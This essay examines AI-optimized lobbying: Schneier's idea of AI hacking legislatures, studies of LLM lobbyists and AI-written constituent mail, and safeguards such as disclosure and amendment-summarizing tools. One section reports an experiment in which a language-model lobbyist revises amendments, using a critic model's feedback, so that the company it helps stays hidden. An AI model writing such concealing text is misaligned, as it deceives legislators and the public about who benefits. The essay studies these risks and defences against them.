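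The experiments also excluded many of the legislators with the most control over the agenda. Zelizer excluded party leaders. Camp and colleagues excluded them from the northern experiments, and also excluded key committee leaders from the last of these. In the first northern experiment, the lobbyist needed to contact the party leaders and would not let random assignment decide whether that happened. The null results are therefore good evidence that sending facts to ordinary members late in the process does little, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of lobbying a chair over what goes into a bill.

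That gap does not prove that lobbying chairs and drafters works. The donor experiment shows that some groups can reach senior staff more easily, but not what they gain from it. An interest group with several amendments of similar importance could help test this by randomly choosing which ones to offer to the committee's drafters, then checking which appear in the final text. The group would have to give up some changes it wanted, which may be why such experiments are rare.

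## The risk of AI-optimized political strategy

Lobbyists decide which legislators to approach, what to ask for and when. In an AI-optimized political strategy, AI would do part of this work by searching for the actions most likely to produce a desired political outcome. The security expert Bruce Schneier described an early version of this worry in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay on how AI might exploit the rules of financial, legal and political systems.

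### Hacking a set of rules

Schneier defines a hack as something that follows the rules of a system, such as a computer or a tax code, but subverts their intent. For example, large technology companies have cut their tax bills by moving profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, which was legal but not what lawmakers in the countries involved intended. Schneier also counts gerrymandering (drawing election districts to favor one party), the filibuster and provisions hidden in large bills as hacks.

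A 2017 US tax law shows the difference between a mistake and a hack. Congress wrote the law hastily, partly by hand. Its new rule for children's unearned income accidentally taxed military death benefits paid to children at the high rates used for trusts and estates, and some bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug because nobody could use it to lower their taxes. The law also gave oil and gas investment partnerships a special tax break. Schneier considers deliberately inserting such a provision a hack of the legislative process, whether or not the sponsor understands what it does.

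Much political strategy uses the legislative process as intended rather than hacking it. For example, a group might find undecided members and send them accurate evidence, and AI could help with that too. Schneier acknowledges that the distinction between hacking and legitimate strategy is partly a matter of opinion.

Schneier argues that AI can search for hacks only if a computer can represent the rules, someone defines the goal, and the AI gets feedback on how well it is doing. The board game Go meets all three conditions. Because legislatures meet them poorly, Schneier expected AI to find hacks in finance first. He wrote that it would be "a long time" before AI could model how people behave in groups and invent new ways to hack legislatures.

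### Turning politics into data

In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* (2021, updated 2023), Sanders and Schneier ask what data an AI would need to hack a political system. They describe two ways to represent a legislature in numbers.

In a graph, points represent people and organizations, and links represent relationships such as lobbying or shared committee work. The graph can also include details about each point, such as party and seniority, and about each link, such as how often two people communicate. The influence networks built from votes are simple graphs of this kind. A sequence lists events such as meetings, hearings and votes in order, along with who took part in each.

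| Representation | What a model could predict | Data needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | The outcome of a whole process, such as whether a bill passes | Thousands of graphs with known outcomes |
| Graph | A relationship that is not on record | Thousands of links |
| Graph | A person's unstated position | Hundreds of people or organizations |
| Sequence | The likely outcome after a series of events | Dated records of past events and their outcomes |
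| Sequence | The next event, such as an opponent's response | Dated records of past events |

Congress has enough members for predictions about individuals. Predictions about whole networks are harder because a legislature's relationships change slowly, so most bills in a term share nearly the same network. Even collecting one graph from each US state legislature every two years would produce only about 500 graphs in 20 years.

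To turn a prediction into a strategy, a user would change the input, such as by adding a relationship, and check whether the predicted outcome improved. But a model trained on past records learns only which networks accompany success, not whether they cause it, so the prediction could fail, just as collecting cosponsors might not help an unpopular bill.

Sanders and Schneier also have doubts. They knew of no data set suitable for these tasks. Researchers could build one from legislative records, but they might have to reconstruct past communications or use shared committee membership as a rough substitute. Machine learning models also often appear to solve a task and then fail on more realistic cases. Generations of intelligent people have tried and failed to achieve political outcomes reliably, so the task may be very hard for any strategist.

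For these reasons, Sanders and Schneier thought the more likely near-term threat was a human strategist using AI for narrower jobs, such as analyzing large collections of documents.

### From a forecast to a working strategy

A complete strategy would need a forecast, an estimate of each possible action's effect, a way to search through the actions, the means to carry them out, and feedback on the results. The evidence is much stronger for some of these parts than for others.

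In realistic tests on later cases, existing forecasts had only 5% to 23% less error than a simple baseline. That improvement is enough to help a lobbyist decide which of several thousand bills to read, but it is much less useful for planning a campaign around a few undecided members.

Estimates of an action's effects are scarcer. A strategist would need to know how a particular action would affect a particular member on a particular bill. The field experiments on lobbying tested only a few actions, mostly on ordinary members and little-known bills.

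Given every member's preferences, a computer can quickly search the possible voting orders and find one that wins. But when those preferences are poorly estimated, a wider search also finds more actions that look good only by chance.

Suppose a strategist compares 100 possible actions. Their true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The strategist estimates each effect with a standard error of 6.6 points, roughly what an experiment on all of Michigan's legislators would give. If the effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the action with the highest estimate will on average perform as follows:

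| Actions compared | Standard error of each estimate | Estimated effect of the top choice | True effect of the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 points | 18.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 23.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 3.3 points | 11.2 points | 5.1 points |

Halving the error improves the choice of action more than comparing ten times as many actions does, but it requires about four times as many legislators, and Michigan has only 148. A faster computer cannot make up for that shortage, although a strategist could combine results from several states if the actions worked similarly in each.

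Feedback on final outcomes is slow and rare. Suppose a new strategy raises a bill's chance of passing from 50% to 60%, which would be a large gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a researcher would need to use the strategy on nearly 400 bills and compare them with nearly 400 others, but the entire 118th Congress enacted only 274 laws.

Replies, meetings and cosponsorships give quicker feedback, but a campaign that maximizes them may not win more votes. Similarly, the climate emails that raised concern did not win more petition signatures.

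Sanders and Schneier suggest that an AI could practice in a simulated political system, much as officers train in war games. Current simulations of legislators depend heavily on party and predict too few abstentions. An AI trained on them could learn strategies that exploit the simulation's errors and might not work on real legislators.

### What language models add

Language models have made the most difference to carrying out a strategy, since much of a lobbyist's work is reading and writing. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested language models on two early steps in that work: finding bills that matter to a company and writing to their sponsors.

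Nay gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a bill's title, summary and subjects, along with a company's description of its own business, and asked it to judge whether the bill might affect the company. The model was right on 75.1% of 485 bill-company pairs, compared with 70.9% for always answering "no", so it removed about 14% of the baseline's errors. The previous version was right on 52.2%.

The model also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Nay considers these scores relatively well calibrated, but the model was right on only 79% of the 433 pairs where its score was above 90. A firm that trusted the scores would have missed relevant bills or wasted time on irrelevant ones. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, includes the same task, so it is easy to repeat with newer models.

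The model wrote a letter to the sponsor of each bill it classified as relevant. In one example, it wrote on behalf of a drug company about a bill that would make Medicare, the US health program for older people, negotiate drug prices. The first letter praised the negotiations, even though they could reduce the company's income. After Nay added instructions about the company's commercial interests, the letter included a request that negotiators take research costs into account. Nay did not test whether such letters persuade anyone.

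### AI-written letters to legislators

In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe an experiment in which they sent AI-written messages to legislators. In 2020, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers used these as examples for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

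Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often. Reply rates were almost the same on gun control and health, and the difference on education was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for the AI-written emails was only about 4 points lower.

Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that an office found the message credible. This is reasonable, but some offices may answer nearly everything, and a polite reply does not mean that the legislator changed position. The experiment therefore shows that AI-written mail could get replies from legislative offices, but it does not show that such mail could change votes.

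Some emails contained obvious errors, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, which would tend to narrow the gap in replies. But the experiment took place before most legislators had heard of ChatGPT, and their offices may be more suspicious now.

In the longer run, letters that take little effort to write could make all letters less useful. If a letter is no longer a sign of effort, legislators have good reason to discount the mail, including letters from constituents who do care.

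### Wording that hides who benefits

*Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, including Nay, 2024) studied whether a language model could write an amendment that helps a company without revealing which one. The researchers matched 936 bills in Congress with companies whose business related to them, producing 4,439 bill-company pairs.

One copy of a model played a lobbyist and drafted an amendment to help the chosen company. Another copy played a critic. It received the amendment and descriptions of the 4 to 12 companies matched with the bill, compared the companies two at a time, and ranked them by how much each would benefit. If the critic ranked the chosen company first, the lobbyist received the critic's explanation and revised the draft, up to two times.

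The table shows results for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, measured in billions (B) of adjustable values. "Benefit achieved" is the share of planned benefits that another model judged the amendment would produce.

| Model in both roles | Company identified, first draft | Company identified, third draft | Benefit achieved, first draft | Benefit achieved, third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 45% | 31% | 88% | 66% |
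| Qwen 14B | 61% | 36% | 96% | 87% |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 41% | 96% | 84% |

The exercise ended as soon as the critic failed, so the critic's success rate would have fallen somewhat even if the lobbyist had tried again without learning anything. For the largest model, three unrelated attempts would have reduced the rate from 84% to about 59%. It actually fell to 41%, which suggests that the feedback helped the lobbyist. The critic still did about twice as well as random guessing, which would have picked the right company 21% of the time.

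The results are hard to apply to real legislatures because the critic's task differed from a legislator's. The critic had a short list of possible beneficiaries, which a reader of a real bill would not have. But legislative staff often know who asked for a clause, and the critic lacked that information. Some amendments also helped several companies, so the critic may sometimes have been right to rank a company other than the intended one first. Dogra and colleagues had ten people check the quality of a sample of amendments, but did not test whether people could identify the company each amendment was meant to help.

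The researchers also found that the lobbyist was most successful on bills from several states whose legislatures rank low for professionalism. This is weak evidence about those legislatures, because the bills came from Congress.

### How lobbyists and legislators use AI

Lobbyists were cautious about AI at first. In an early Bloomberg Government article, *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, one adviser was surprised that they were not using it more. Law360's *Firms Taking Cautious Approach To AI-Assisted Lobbying* reports that large law firms worried about accuracy and client confidentiality. Canadian lobbyists interviewed in *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026) said that AI saves time but cannot replace strategy or relationships. These articles quote individual lobbyists and do not measure how many firms use AI or whether it helps them win.

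The evidence of AI use is clearer in bill drafting. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that congressional staff and outside groups are using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. Four staffers told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House. A person who has advised the House's drafting lawyers said the lawyers take longer to fix an AI-written bill than to start again.

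In January 2026, a group of conservative House Republicans used a more specialized tool to craft a budget plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). Some budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but a Senate rule excludes provisions with no budgetary effect from these bills. The group built the tool to write text that complies with this rule and to anticipate Democrats' objections.

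This comes fairly close to Schneier's conditions for AI hacking. The rule is written down, the goal is clear, and the Senate official who interprets the rules provides feedback. It is a hack if a provision is only worded to look as though it is about the budget. The article describes the tool's launch, so it cannot show whether the resulting text would survive a challenge.

### Revisiting the "long time"

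Schneier expected a long wait because legal and political rules are ambiguous, and in 2021 ambiguity was hard to translate into a form that a computer could use. Language models have removed much of that obstacle because they work directly with ordinary text. AI agents can now also carry out long, multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. Reading a thousand-page bill, comparing it with existing law and proposing new wording is similar work.

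In *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, Schneier (2023) wrote that AI would "someday soon" optimize lobbying strategy. He also predicted "micro-legislation", small provisions that quietly benefit one person or group.

The 2021 judgment now looks too cautious about finding and wording provisions, but more accurate about predicting how groups of legislators behave. The best simulation of the European Parliament was only slightly more accurate than assuming that each group follows its spokesperson, and none of the studies discussed here shows an AI planning a campaign that changed a law. More capable agents could improve on those results, but they would still lack private information and have few outcomes to learn from.

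### The case for serious concern

A strategy that rarely succeeds can still be worth using if it costs very little. Suppose AI allows an interest group to pursue 1,000 small provisions instead of ten, and each has a 1% chance of becoming law. The group would win an average of ten provisions instead of 0.1, even if the AI were no better than a human at choosing or arguing for them.

Legislators and their staff have limited time, which weakens this argument. If every group sent a hundred times as many requests, each request would get less attention and be less likely to succeed. Opposing groups could also use AI to find and fight provisions they disliked. The danger is therefore greatest for provisions that nobody examines, such as clauses in a huge package that affect only one company.

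Experiments have studied deceptive clauses less than any other part of lobbying. Even if an AI writes such a clause, somebody with access still has to put it into the bill, though the AI may make it easier to find wording that a busy drafter will accept.

Another reason for concern is that private models could be much better than the published ones, which researchers test on public data. A party leader's office or a large lobbying firm may have years of notes on what members wanted, promised and did, and could train a model on them. But such notes may be incomplete or inconsistent, and the people who wrote them already use what they know, so AI could add little. Outsiders have no way to measure the benefit.

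### The case for doubt

The long record of failed political strategies is good evidence against the possibility of an AI that can produce any result on demand, but weaker evidence against one that gives one side an advantage. The failures suggest that politics is hard to control, since opponents respond, events intervene, and members have convictions of their own. But strategists usually compete with each other, so one side often loses however skilled both are. Chess players often lose too, yet better players still have an advantage.

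The lack of causal data is a stronger reason for doubt, because better reasoning alone cannot fix it. An AI that has read every study of lobbying still has only a few experiments to learn from. This limit could weaken, since an organization that contacts thousands of offices a year could learn more about what works than academics have. It would still learn more slowly about rare, important actions, such as persuading a committee chair to take up a bill, than about small actions it repeats often.

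Lobbyists' claim that AI cannot replace relationships deserves some weight, though they have an interest in believing it. Even if they are right, AI could make them more effective. A lobbyist who already has a committee chair's trust could use it to prepare for meetings and answer objections.

AI could also help people who cannot afford lobbyists. Nay points out that cheaper analysis and letters could help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded groups, though campaign donations may matter more than anything written. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), Sanders and Schneier suggest that AI could learn people's views and act politically on their behalf, making government more responsive if people keep up their own democratic habits. In his 2023 essay, Schneier expected the already powerful to benefit most. Which prediction is right could depend on access to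 lawmakers, because a letter does little for someone who cannot get a meeting.

### Disclosure and checks on senders

Nay asks how lobbying disclosure laws should change as AI does more of the lobbying. US federal law does not require groups to report which legislators they lobbied. Requiring them to report the text they supplied would help readers find out who benefits from a clause, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Canada's lobbying commissioner, quoted by Cnockaert, says lobbyists who use AI must already take reasonable steps not to mislead with any data they share.

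One drawback of disclosure is that detailed records of contacts would also supply some of the data that Sanders and Schneier found missing. The case for publishing every conversation is therefore weaker than the case for publishing a provision's origin, which legislators need to know before they can judge the provision.

Fake mail requires a different safeguard. The US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on internet rules in 2017. Kreps and Kriner note that only 6% were unique, which made the manipulation easy to detect. Language models can make every message different, so counting duplicates will no longer work.

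Software that detects AI-written text is a poor way for legislative offices to screen email. Kreps and Kriner report that it can reach close to 90% accuracy. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails, of which AI wrote 100, and the software classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would flag 90 AI-written emails and 90 written by people, so half of its warnings would be wrong. Real constituents also use AI to help them write. Offices would do better to check whether the sender exists and lives in the district. Kreps and Kriner also recommend polls and town meetings, which are harder to flood with invented constituents.

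### Time to read and tools to help

Hidden provisions are most likely to survive when legislators have no time to read the bills. Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) reports that the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days, and that several lawmakers said the pace encouraged them to use AI. In Congress, House drafting lawyers prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress, according to testimony cited by Stan. Their office had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress, and 58% of its attorneys have less than ten years' service.

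A minimum period between publishing legislative text and voting on it would give members, journalists and rival groups time to find out who benefits, but it would also slow down ordinary lawmaking. Sanders and Schneier warn that adding obstacles out of fear of AI could favor those who want to keep existing policy. They see a similar trade-off in dividing power among several institutions, which limits the damage from manipulating one of them but gives an attacker more targets.

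Better tools could help readers without adding delay. *LaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes a system the French government built to handle amendments. Members of the French parliament sometimes propose thousands of amendments to obstruct a bill, and officials have to send each one to the right department, look for similar texts and write a neutral summary for ministers.

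For the 2024 budget bill, the software assigned 94% of about 5,400 amendments to departments in under ten minutes. It also matched about a sixth of them with similar texts. These steps used simple rules and text comparison. A language model trained on 15,397 amendments and summaries from 2023 bills wrote the new summaries.

Ten experienced drafters scored summaries of 30 amendments without knowing who or what had written each summary. The language model's summaries averaged 15.1 out of 20, compared with 16.5 for those by human drafters. The standard deviations were 6.8 points for the model and 5.2 for the humans, so some of the model's summaries were probably poor. When there are many amendments, a rough summary may still be better than none. But a neutral summary only describes what an amendment does, and officials also need to know whom it helps.

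In Dogra and colleagues' experiment, the largest model used as a critic identified the hidden beneficiary of 84% of first drafts, which suggests that a similar tool could help detect hidden benefits. Its success fell by half when the lobbyist could learn from its answers, so legislatures that relied on such a checker would have to consider who else could use it. France published its summarizing model, which makes the system easier to trust and improve, but publishing a checker for hidden benefits would let lobbyists test their drafts against it.

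Congress has been slower to build its own tools. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a House aide who made a program to track which bills were coming to the floor. An aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he used Claude for much of his work but did not know all the rules on what Congress permits.

Schneier proposes that legislators, watchdog groups or journalists use AI to look for loopholes in a bill before it passes. This would make loopholes public, but legislators would still have to agree to close them. The 2017 tax law raised taxes on bereaved military families, and Congress did not repeal that change until December 2019.
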